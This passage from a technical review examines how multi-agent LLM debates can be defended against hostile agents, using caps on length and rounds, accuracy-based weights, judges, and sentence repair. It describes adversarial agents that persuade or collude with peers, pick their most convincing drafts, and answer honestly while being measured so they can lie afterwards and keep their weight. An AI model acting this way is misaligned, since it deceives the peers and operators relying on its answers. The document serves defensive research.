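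A limit on rounds works less well if the aggregation rule favours late answers. When WISE combines the scores from k rounds, it multiplies those from round ℓ by ℓ / (k(k + 1)). In a three-round debate, the last round counts three times as much as the first. Favouring later rounds makes sense if feedback corrects mistakes, but under attack it gives the most weight to the answers the adversary has had longest to influence.

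### What a short message can still do

A limit on visible text doesn't control how an adversary chooses its words. Suppose each short draft has a 10% chance of persuading a particular honest agent, independently of the others, and the adversary can recognize a draft that would work. With m drafts, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − (1 − 0.1)ᵐ

If each draft independently has a 10% chance of succeeding, an adversary that can always pick the best one succeeds 65% of the time with ten drafts and 88% with twenty. These figures are too high because real drafts resemble one another and an adversary can't judge them perfectly, but selection can still make a short message much more dangerous. GPT-4o, for example, lost accuracy on TruthfulQA only when Amayuelas and colleagues selected the most convincing hostile arguments. Only a limit on total compute restricts such selection.

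A stronger adversary can also do more damage with an argument of the same length. Ko and colleagues asked the 7B deciding agent which software tool suited a request. Its accuracy was 73.8% when the 7B adversary argued in one sentence and 67.6% when the 14B adversary did. Three paragraphs from the 7B adversary lowered it only to 72.6%. On BBQ, however, three paragraphs from the 7B adversary did more damage than one sentence from the 14B adversary.

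Colluders need even less text. In another test by Ko and colleagues, every agent was limited to a one-sentence explanation and the number of adversaries varied. On the BBQ gender questions, the 14B agent scored 83.4% with no adversaries, 65.1% with two among its five peers and 40.2% with three. GPT-4o fell from 93.5% to 65.9% with three. Despite the limit, the colluders together gave the deciding agent several sentences in favour of the same wrong answer.

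Lone adversaries can also do great damage without longer messages. The hostile newcomer that halved Llama-70B's accuracy had the same token limit as its peers, and the trained persuader that Ju and colleagues tested did its damage with short messages.

### When a refutation is longer than the claim

An equal cap can favour the adversary, because a false claim may take fewer words than the argument against it. In the cube problem from Du and colleagues' experiment, the products at the corners add up to 1001, and the question asks for the sum of the six face numbers. An adversary could argue for the wrong answer in 13 words: "The corner numbers come from the face numbers, so the totals match: 1001."

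An honest agent has to explain why the corner total is the product of three sums, one for each pair of opposite faces, and then factor 1001 to find those sums. This takes about 60 words, and the agent may need more to explain why the adversary's shortcut fails. A 30-word cap cuts the proof off halfway, although the adversary's false argument still fits.

A looser cap lets the honest agent finish, but it also lets the adversary make more claims. Suppose each message can have N words, a false claim takes a words, and refuting it takes r words. In one round, the adversary can make N/a claims and h honest agents can refute h × N/r of them, if they divide the work perfectly. The adversary makes claims faster than the honest agents can refute them when

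r > h × a

The cap, N, doesn't appear in this condition, so changing it doesn't change which side is faster. If a claim takes 20 words and a refutation takes 60, two honest agents fall behind one adversary at any cap. With a cap of 120 words per agent, for example, the adversary can make six claims while the honest agents can refute only four. Four honest agents could keep up, but a standard debate doesn't assign claims to agents, so several may answer the same claim and leave others unanswered.

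Limiting the number of claims may therefore work better than tightening the word limit. If each agent can give only one reason per message, with enough space to support it, two honest agents have room to refute the adversary's claim. An adversary could still pack several claims into one reason, so the software would need to detect this.

Some falsehoods are easier to refute than to defend. An agent might argue at length that 8,633 is prime, but an opponent can disprove it with "89 × 97 = 8,633". Tight caps suit tasks where wrong answers have short, checkable disproofs, and they are riskier where an honest agent has to explain a long derivation or supply missing background.

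### What caps cost honest agents

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, measured how much cutting messages short harms debates without an adversary. Three agents, each built on a different model, debated hard mathematics problems for three rounds. The software cut off messages that exceeded a limit in the first two rounds but let the agents write complete answers in the last. The limits were percentiles of each model's usual message length, so a limit at the 75th percentile left about three quarters of its messages intact.

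| Limit in the first two rounds | Accuracy | Cost compared with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 100% |
| 85th to 95th percentile | 60.7% | 90.3% |
| 80th to 90th percentile | 60.0% | 88.5% |
| 75th percentile | 58.8% | 85.9% |
| Tightest limit tested | 52.8% | 68.5% |

Accuracy varied by two or three points between runs, so the differences among the looser limits are uncertain, but the tightest limit clearly lowered accuracy. A vote over independent answers scored 62.0% with the same compute, so an operator who couldn't allow longer messages would have done better to use the vote instead of the debate.

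A debate can also stay well under its total token limit while individual messages reach their own limits. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* compared three methods that could each generate at most 960 tokens per question. The first allowed one model all 960 tokens for a single answer, and the second allowed 320 tokens for each of three independent answers. The third was a debate in which two agents each had 192 tokens for an opening message, 128 for a rebuttal and 64 for a closing message, and a moderator had 192 for a verdict.

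On school arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.3% with a single answer, 83.3% with a vote and 60.7% with the debate. The short messages may have contributed to the debate's low score, but the experiment did not separate their effect from that of the debate. Ministral 3 8B did better with the debate (79.3%) than with the vote (74.7%), but scored highest with a single answer (90.7%).

On questions that combine facts from several passages, only 0.3% of Llama's debates used 90% or more of the 960-token budget. But rebuttals used about 85% of their allowance on average, so some probably ran out of space. Closing messages and verdicts used about 15% of theirs.

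Limits on hidden reasoning can distort a comparison between methods. Ferreira and colleagues found that their software had accidentally limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thinking instead of 40,960. Debate scored 3.2 points higher than voting under this limit on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, but 0.6 points lower with the full allowance. Neither difference was statistically significant. The limit had mostly hurt the independent answers, because models ran out of tokens partway through a derivation. In later debate rounds, they could finish sooner by starting from their peers' answers.

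An adversary could benefit from this shortcut, because an honest agent that runs out of space for its own reasoning has to rely more on what other agents tell it. Ferreira and colleagues included no hostile agents, so they did not measure this effect, but the possibility is a reason to give honest agents ample room to reason even when their messages have to be short.

The earlier copying model shows how these costs offset the benefits of a cap. If honest agents are right 70% of the time and some of their answers go unfinished, each one casts a right vote with probability

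0.7 × (1 − copying rate) × (1 − unfinished rate)

At a copying rate of 20%, a panel of three with one adversary answers 31.4% of questions correctly. A cap that halves the copying rate raises accuracy to 39.7% if every honest agent finishes its answer. If the cap also stops 10% of honest answers from finishing, accuracy is 32.1%, which removes nearly all of the benefit. The cap does little to hinder the adversary, which can state its chosen answer without solving the problem.

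### Testing a cap under attack

Agarwal and Khanna come closest to testing a cap directly. They gave both debaters the same word limit, and most of their judges did best when that limit was medium, which suggests that a cap can be too tight as well as too loose. But neither debater read the other's text, so the experiment doesn't show how a cap affects whether agents persuade each other.

Ye and colleagues tested token limits and an adversarial setting, but they did not vary the limits in that setting, so their results don't show whether shorter messages would have weakened the attack.

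A full test would run the same debates at several limits, each applied equally to all agents, first with an honest agent and then with an adversary in its place. It should report group accuracy, the flip rate and the share of unfinished answers for each limit. The adversary would also have to adapt to each limit, because cutting off an argument written for a looser limit would make the cap look more effective than it is. A separate run should let the adversary choose among many drafts, to show how much the cap still protects the debate when the operator can't limit the adversary's compute.

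### Setting a cap

To choose a first cap, an operator can give honest agents questions with known answers, set no token limit, and record the lengths of the correct solutions. If half of them fit in 150 tokens and 95% fit in 400, a cap of 400 is a better first choice than 150. The results from Ye and colleagues also support a limit near the top of the usual range. Harder questions need longer solutions, so the test questions should match those the panel will face.

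Every agent should have the same length limit. Ye and colleagues based their limits on each model's usual output, which makes sense for honest agents but would give a long-winded adversary a higher limit. Models also split text into tokens differently, so a mixed panel needs one common measure, such as words or tokens counted with a single model's tokenizer.

Honest agents need room to reply as well as to state their own case. If there is only one exchange, nobody reads a rebuttal before the agents give their final answers, so the first messages have to contain complete solutions. If there is a second exchange, rebuttals should have enough space to quote a claim and explain the error. In the 960-token debates, some of the allowance for the little-used closing messages could have gone to rebuttals. The final answer should have its own field so that cutting an explanation short doesn't remove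 the vote.

Evaluations should count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones. In some of Ferreira and colleagues' debates, the transcript filled the context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once), and agents returned blank answers. One model scored 24% on GPQA with a window of about 16,000 tokens and 82% with one of about 131,000. Because the scoring treated blanks as wrong, debate at first appeared 1.84 points worse than voting. After the researchers reran the affected debates with larger windows, the difference was 0.06 points.

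An adversary that writes long messages could cause the same failure, and capping visible length helps prevent it. Ferreira and colleagues recommend a context window large enough for the number of agents times the number of rounds times the token limit per turn. With five agents, three rounds and a limit of 400 tokens per turn, the window needs 6,000 tokens, plus space for the question and any hidden reasoning.

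## Comparing the fixes and combining them

A weight changes the count and a cap changes the argument, so their effects are easiest to compare on a single debate.

### One debate under every rule

Five agents answer a four-option question whose right answer is A. They answer alone, read one another's arguments and answer again.

| Agent | First answer | Final answer | Final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
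| Honest 1 | A | A | 0.9 |
| Honest 2 | A | B | 0.6 |
| Honest 3 | A | B | 0.6 |
| Honest 4 | C | A | 0.8 |
| Adversary | B | B | 1.0 |

The exchange corrected one honest agent and misled two. The group's answer now depends on the aggregation rule.

| Rule | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, first answers | 3 | 1 | A |
| Majority vote, final answers | 2 | 3 | B |
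| Final vote without the adversary | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Final answers weighted by stated confidence | 1.7 | 2.2 | B |
| The same, with the adversary's weight set to 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | A |
| ReConcile's rescaled weights | 1.3 | 1.2 | A |
| *Free-MAD*'s scores for both rounds | 3.0 | 2.5 | A |

Cutting the adversary's weight to 0.3 lets A win only because the two persuaded agents were unsure. If each had stated a confidence of 0.75, B would have won by 1.8 to 1.7. ReConcile's scale also depends on the two agents being unsure, because it gives a confidence of 0.6 almost no weight. If each had stated 0.65, B would have won under this scale by 1.6 to 1.3.

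The other agents are poorly placed to set the 0.3, because two of the four have just accepted the adversary's argument and have little reason to distrust the adversary. An operator can avoid this problem by scoring every agent on questions with known answers.

A judge that goes by the number of supporters will return B, which three agents support at the end. A judge can choose A instead, because two agents still support it, but only if it prefers their case to the case for B. The full log would help, because it shows that both agents who switched to B late had first chosen A.

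A token cap doesn't change any total in the table. It could have helped only earlier, by keeping one of the two persuaded agents at A, which would have given A a 3–2 win. But the cap would also have had to leave room for the argument that moved the fourth agent from C to A. If that agent had stayed at C, keeping one of those two at A would have produced only a 2–2 tie.

### Five rules on the same honest debates

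Bilgin and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind with real models, though without an adversary. Panels of three, five and seven agents debated 100 questions from each of four sets: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, StrategyQA, and CUAD, which asks yes-or-no questions about contracts. Agents spoke in turn, in at most five sentences, for up to five rounds. The paper compares these rules:

- *Early majority* stops at the end of the first round in which more than half the agents agree.
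- *Unanimity* waits for all of them to agree, and otherwise falls back on early majority.
- *Verbal confidence* runs all five rounds and picks the answer with the highest average stated confidence.
- *Stance entropy* stops once the answers are concentrated enough, and picks the most common one.
- The *judge*, GPT-5-mini, scores the arguments in two rounds, and early majority decides unless the same answer leads both times.

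Entropy measures how spread out the answers are. If pᵢ is the share of agents that chose option i, and n is the number of agents, the debate stops when

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ < H_max × (1 − e^(−0.14n))

H_max is the entropy when every option is equally common, which is 2 bits for four options. With five agents, the threshold is 1.01 bits.

In the example above, the first answers have an entropy of 1.37 bits, so the debate continues. The final answers have 0.97 bits, so it stops and returns B. Early majority would have stopped one round sooner and returned A. The judge's fallback also helps A. Early majority checks the first round before the second, so B wins only if the judge puts it ahead both times. Unanimity helps an adversary most, because an agent that never gives up its wrong answer prevents unanimity on the right one. The debate then either runs to the last round or ends with everyone agreeing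 with the adversary.

With five honest agents from three model families, the rules differed little.

| Rule | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | CUAD | Tokens per MMLU question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model in the panel | 71.6% | 51.4% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 287 |
| Early majority | 76.0% | 53.8% | 68.2% | 68.6% | 1,170 |
| Unanimity | 76.6% | 53.6% | 67.8% | 70.2% | 1,882 |
| Verbal confidence | 72.8% | 51.2% | 70.2% | 71.6% | 5,936 |
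| Stance entropy | 76.2% | 53.6% | 68.0% | 69.8% | 1,093 |
| Judge | 77.0% | 54.0% | 68.8% | 69.8% | 2,547 |

The judge led on the two exam sets, but by less than the usual variation between runs. On StrategyQA and CUAD, no rule matched the best single model. Panel size did not consistently change how much the judge helped in these mixed panels. On MMLU, the judge matched early majority with three agents, beat it by 1.0 point with five and trailed it by 0.2 points with seven.

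The judge, GPT-5-mini, clearly helped only when the debaters were much weaker than it was. With Phi-4-mini agents on MMLU, its lead over early majority grew from 6.8 points in panels of three to 9.0 in panels of seven. Even then, GPT-5-mini was far more accurate answering alone, and it used about 550 tokens per question, compared with about 1,300 for the judged debate among three agents. When it judged copies of itself, accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.8 points across all four sets and three panel sizes. The large gains are therefore weak evidence of how well a judge would resist an adversary.

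### More agents, or a different order of speaking

*When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara et al., 2026) reports that one persuasive adversary lowered accuracy by 10–40% and raised agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably help, nor did simple defensive prompts. Choosing the best of several drafts and retrieving documents to quote, both common ways of improving a model's answers, strengthened the attack. Retrieval made flawed arguments more credible even when the retrieved material was poor. The paper's abstract gives no results for judges, confidence weights or compute caps, so these findings mainly rule out simpler alternatives to them.

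Zhang, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *When Allies Turn Foes*, are more optimistic about adding agents. They tested one to five honest agents against one or two adversaries and found that resistance generally rose with the number of honest agents, though not at every step. Their measure of resistance may explain part of the disagreement. It multiplies how late honest agents first adopt the adversary's answer by the share of their answers that differ from it. In a three-round debate, an agent that adopts the adversary's answer in round two and keeps it scores 2/4 × 1/3, or 0.17, and one that never adopts it scores 1. An agent that switches to some other wrong answer also scores 1, so a panel can score well and still be wrong.

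Their result on speaking order is more useful, because it takes no extra resources to apply. Panels were most vulnerable when agents spoke one after another from the start, and least vulnerable when all of them wrote at once and read only the previous round. When agents speak in sequence, those after the adversary read its argument before forming an answer, so the panel has no independent first vote to fall back on. Speaking in sequence was harmless in Bilgin and colleagues' panels, which had no adversary, but it would be a poor choice for a panel with one.

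Zhang and colleagues also kept the adversary out until the honest agents had agreed, and the agents then resisted it better. An operator could copy this by letting trusted agents settle on an answer before an unfamiliar agent joins, but an honest newcomer would then find it harder to correct them.

### Weights set from known answers

*Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of aggregation rules under attack. Three different models answered each question, then spent two rounds proposing answers, challenging them or conceding. One or two were adversaries that argued against the right answer while trying to blend in. The tasks were true-or-false claims, medical questions from PubMedQA (answered yes, no or maybe) and questions from MMLU.

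The operator scored each agent on about 25 questions with known answers. A simple method uses these scores to exclude from the vote any agent that does no better than chance. Another gives each agent a log-odds weight, and a more detailed version also learns which wrong answers each agent tends to give. The table compares these methods with Mixture-of-Agents, in which a stronger model reads the arguments and writes the final answer, much as a judge would.

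| Rule | Claims, 1 / 2 adversaries | PubMedQA, 1 / 2 | MMLU, 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.3% / 36.9% | 44.2% / 20.9% | 67.1% / 43.3% |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 56.1% / 48.3% | 38.0% / 22.7% | 73.3% / 66.1% |
| Dropping agents near or below chance | 75.1% / 66.1% | 59.6% / 57.0% | 76.7% / 68.3% |
| Log-odds weights | 79.4% / 73.4% | 60.8% / 47.1% | 73.3% / 69.8% |
| Weights with learned error patterns | 81.2% / 89.2% | 74.4% / 84.0% | 75.2% / 72.1% |
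| Weights estimated without known answers | 66.4% / 17.8% | 56.4% / 28.2% | 77.4% / 0.1% |

Without an adversary, the majority vote scored 73.4% on claims, 61.9% on PubMedQA and 77.0% on MMLU. Dropping unreliable agents alone therefore recovered nearly all of the loss from one adversary, or slightly more than all of it. With one adversary, Mixture-of-Agents did better than the plain vote on MMLU but worse on claims and PubMedQA, although its final model was stronger than any agent on the panel.

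Some of the weighted panels did better under attack than honest panels did with a majority vote, because negative weights turned the adversaries' votes into evidence for the right answer. This gain is unreliable because an adversary that knows the rule can answer truthfully often enough to bring its weight back to zero or above.

The Dawid–Skene method infers reliability from agreement alone, so colluders can fool it. When two of the three panel members colluded, it was right on one MMLU question in a thousand (last row).

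Reweighting worked better on the agents' first answers than on the full debate record. With two adversaries on the true-or-false claims, log-odds weights scored 93.3% and 73.6% respectively, because the adversaries had persuaded some honest agents by the later rounds. When all the agents were honest, debate corrected 185 of 4,500 group answers on the claims and made 168 correct ones wrong. It helped more on MMLU, where it corrected 82 answers and made 51 wrong.

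The weights also did not include stated confidence, which would have added little. The honest agents stated about 83% confidence on average but were right 73% of the time. Weighting their votes by confidence gave 73.2% accuracy, against 73.4% for a plain majority.

If an operator does want to use confidence, known answers can show whose confidence to trust. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, have every model spread 100% across the options. On the test questions, they take the probability each model gave to the right answer and set

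weight ∝ exp(average of log(probability given to the right answer))

Suppose two models are each right half the time. One always assigns the right answer a probability of 50%, so its unscaled weight is 0.5. The other assigns it 99% when right and 1% when wrong, so its weight is √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 0.1. The second model gets about a fifth of the first model's weight, although both are right equally often. In panels of seven honest models, these weights raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 84.2% with a majority vote to 87.8%, about the same as the best model alone. Zheng and Zhang report that accuracy also held up when they added artificial members that were confidently wrong. Those members were wrong on the test questions too, and no agents debated.

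### Repairing messages or dropping votes

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, measured the influence of adversaries' messages separately from that of their votes. Their defence, STAR, uses a model to check every sentence that an agent writes. If the agent's confident errors add up to more than a threshold, STAR corrects the agent's message before the others read it and leaves the agent's answer out of the final vote. Two of the five agents were adversaries that could see and build on each other's arguments. The figures are averages over three models and three question sets.

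| Defence | Group accuracy with two cooperating adversaries |
|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| Dropping suspects' votes only | 42.5% |
| Correcting suspects' messages only | 62.7% |
| Both | 69.6% |

Correcting the messages gained 32 points by itself and dropping the hostile votes gained 12, so persuasion did more damage than the votes, even with two hostile votes in a panel of five. Undefended panels scored 35.7% against adversaries working independently and did worse when the adversaries cooperated. Cooperation barely affected STAR, which scored 70.0% against independent adversaries. The defence doubled the tokens per question. A model that can correct a false claim may also be able to answer the question, so some of the gain could again come from the checker's own knowledge.

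Adding votes to an ordinary majority vote can't help if most of the panel is hostile. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) tested a panel with three adversaries among five agents, and a majority vote over 40 sampled answers was less accurate than one answer picked at random. In the paper's alternative, agents take turns writing parts of a single answer. Its accuracy rose from 59.3% to 72.8% as the number of these jointly written answers put to a vote grew from 1 to 40. With four adversaries, more votes lowered the accuracy of this method too.

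### Fixes against threats

| Fix | One hostile vote | Persuasion | False confidence | Collusion | Persuaded judge | Cost | Evidence under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on private first answers | Remains, but matters less in large panels | Full protection | Full protection | Fails when colluders outvote honest agents | No judge | Loses later corrections | Good |
| Weights from stated confidence | Can grow | None | Fails | Can grow | No judge | A few tokens | Mostly arithmetic |
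| Weights from known answers | Shrinks or reverses | None for agents already persuaded | Good protection | Good protection if colluders also lie on the test questions | No judge | About 25 questions with known answers | Good for fixed adversaries, poor for changing ones |
| Message filters and repair | Remains unless the software also drops votes | Partial protection | Depends on the filter | Partial protection | Untested | From almost nothing to twice the tokens | Good, but results vary with the attack |
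| Resistance training | Remains | Strong protection | Untested | Untested | Untested | Training access to every honest model | One study with one adversary at a time |
| Caps on length and rounds | Remains | Partial protection | None | Little protection | May help | Unfinished answers, fewer corrections | Indirect |
| Judge | No direct effect | Partial protection if it sees first answers | Depends on what it sees | Exposed to several matching arguments | Main weakness | One or more model calls | Mixed |
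| Outside check, such as a program test | Can overrule it | Can overrule it | Full protection | Can overrule it | Replaces the judge | A usable test for each question | Honest panels only |

No single fix in the table covers every threat. Voting on agents' first answers and weighting agents by their accuracy on questions with known answers complement each other best, because the first protects honest votes from persuasion and the second reduces the weight of hostile votes. Both also require little extra computation.

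### A combined protocol

An operator who also wants the corrections that debate can produce could combine the fixes in this order:

1. Every agent answers alone, and the software stores the answers before anyone reads them.
2. Each agent may send one message per round, under the same length limit.
3. All agents exchange messages once, at the same time, and answer again.
4. The software counts the first answers and the final answers separately, using weights from questions with known answers.
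5. If both counts name the same answer, that is the result. If they differ, a judge that took no part in the debate chooses between the two.

Storing the first answers has the best support. Stan and Napoletano tested it under attack. In honest panels, Shu found that 96.3% of the verdicts that changed during debate moved towards the visible majority, so a later vote count mostly repeats an earlier one.

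The equal limits in step 2 are partly an inference. Experiments with longer hostile arguments support them, but no study varied a limit shared by all agents in a full debate under attack. Stan and Napoletano came across a reason to limit the number of messages. In an early version of their experiment, the adversary restated its answer about 2.9 times per question while honest agents made one move each, and majority accuracy fell to 29% when the software counted every move as a vote.

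Zhang and colleagues tested simultaneous exchange against an adversary. The case for stopping after one exchange is inferred from debates in which most of the benefit came early, and the evidence is mixed. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that honest panels kept gaining accuracy until about the fourth round, in a pilot with 50 graduate science questions. *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that, on medical questions, a committee with peer review scored only 1.1 points higher than a five-answer vote and used more than twice as many tokens. In a separate test, forcing panels through six rounds brought no consistent gain.

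Stan and Napoletano's results support the weights in step 4 as long as the adversary behaves the same way on the known questions as on the others. The operator can also use the same scores during the exchange. Abedini and colleagues had the system's owner occasionally slip in questions with known answers and set how much influence each agent had on its neighbours. They report that this also worked against attackers who adapted to it.

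Step 5 is the least certain. *HCP-MAD* (2026) describes a similar design, in which unresolved questions go to fresh agents that haven't seen the debate. Ji and colleagues found that combining a judge's ranking with the number of votes raised accuracy from 63.8% to about 70.9% on identical sets of answers. Neither result involved an adversary. Ji and colleagues' judge also ranked right answers below wrong ones, on average, on questions that the answering model almost never got right. This weakness may matter less under attack, since many of the disputes an adversary creates will be about questions honest agents can usually answer. But the judge would also have to read arguments written to mislead it.

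In the five-agent example, suppose each honest agent has a weight of 1 and the adversary has a weight of 0.3. A leads the first count with 3, against 1 for C and 0.3 for B. B leads A by 2.3 to 2 in the final count, so the question goes to the judge. To win, the adversary has to persuade honest agents and then the judge.

Whether the exchange is worth having depends on how good that judge is. Let f be the share of questions on which the exchange fixes the group's answer, b the share on which it breaks it, and s the judge's success on these disputes. Compared with simply using the first count, the protocol gains s × f and loses (1 − s) × b, so it comes out ahead when

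s > b / (f + b)

In Stan and Napoletano's honest MMLU debates, the judge would have to be right in 51/133, or 38%, of disputes, which most judges should manage. An attack raises this threshold steeply. When GPT-3.5 agents debated an adversary on TruthfulQA, the vote's accuracy fell from 47.2% to 21.6%. If the debate corrected 5% of answers, it must have made 30.6% wrong, and the judge would have to be right in 86% of disputes. An operator who expects that much persuasion and lacks a judge that accurate should stop after the first answers and count them with the weights from step 4.

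### What a fair test needs

None of these studies tested the five steps together. Such a test would need an adversary that knows the protocol and adapts to it. The adversary would attack the weights by answering honestly while the operator measures reliability and lying afterwards. Stan and Napoletano found that such an adversary kept the trust it had earned until the operator measured again, and that the weights recovered once about a fifth of the new measurements came from after the change. When adversaries moved between seats at random and lied only some of the time, no rule based on the debate record beat a majority vote. The adversary should also be able to write many drafts and send the judge the one most likely to convince it.

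An attack also works only if it reaches the part of the system that makes the decision. In the same study, a method that samples one model six times seemed immune only because it didn't use the panel's messages. Its accuracy fell sharply when the experimenters put the adversary inside the method.

Methods should be compared at equal compute, including what the defence itself uses. *MADIAVE* (2025) gave a vote and a debate ten model calls each on a product-description task, and the debate scored 87.9% to the vote's 86.7%. But a debate uses more tokens than a vote with the same number of calls. STAR's checks used about 18,300 tokens per question, enough for at least five more independent answers at the panel's usual number of tokens per answer. STAR should therefore be compared with a vote that includes those extra answers.

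Experimenters need to run each panel with and without the defence, both with and without the adversary, to measure how much the defence helps under attack and how much it harms honest debates. W-MSR lowered the scores of Ju and colleagues' panels by 0.5 points without an attack and raised them by 20.7 points under one, so it improves the average score if more than about 2.4% of debates contain an adversary like theirs.

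Any judge should also answer the same questions alone, as a baseline for the debate. In *SLMJury*, the best debate among small judges scored 87.0%, while the same model judging alone scored 87.8% and the best single judge scored 89.6%.

Tie-breaking and sample size can decide a close comparison. In Stan and Napoletano's experiment, up to 22% of one method's PubMedQA predictions under attack were exact ties. Breaking them alphabetically happened to favour the adversaries' answers and lowered the method's score by about 11 points, so ties need to be broken at random. The test also needs far more than 100 questions. At 70% accuracy, the standard error with 100 questions is 4.6 points, which is larger than most of the differences Bilgin and colleagues measured between rules.
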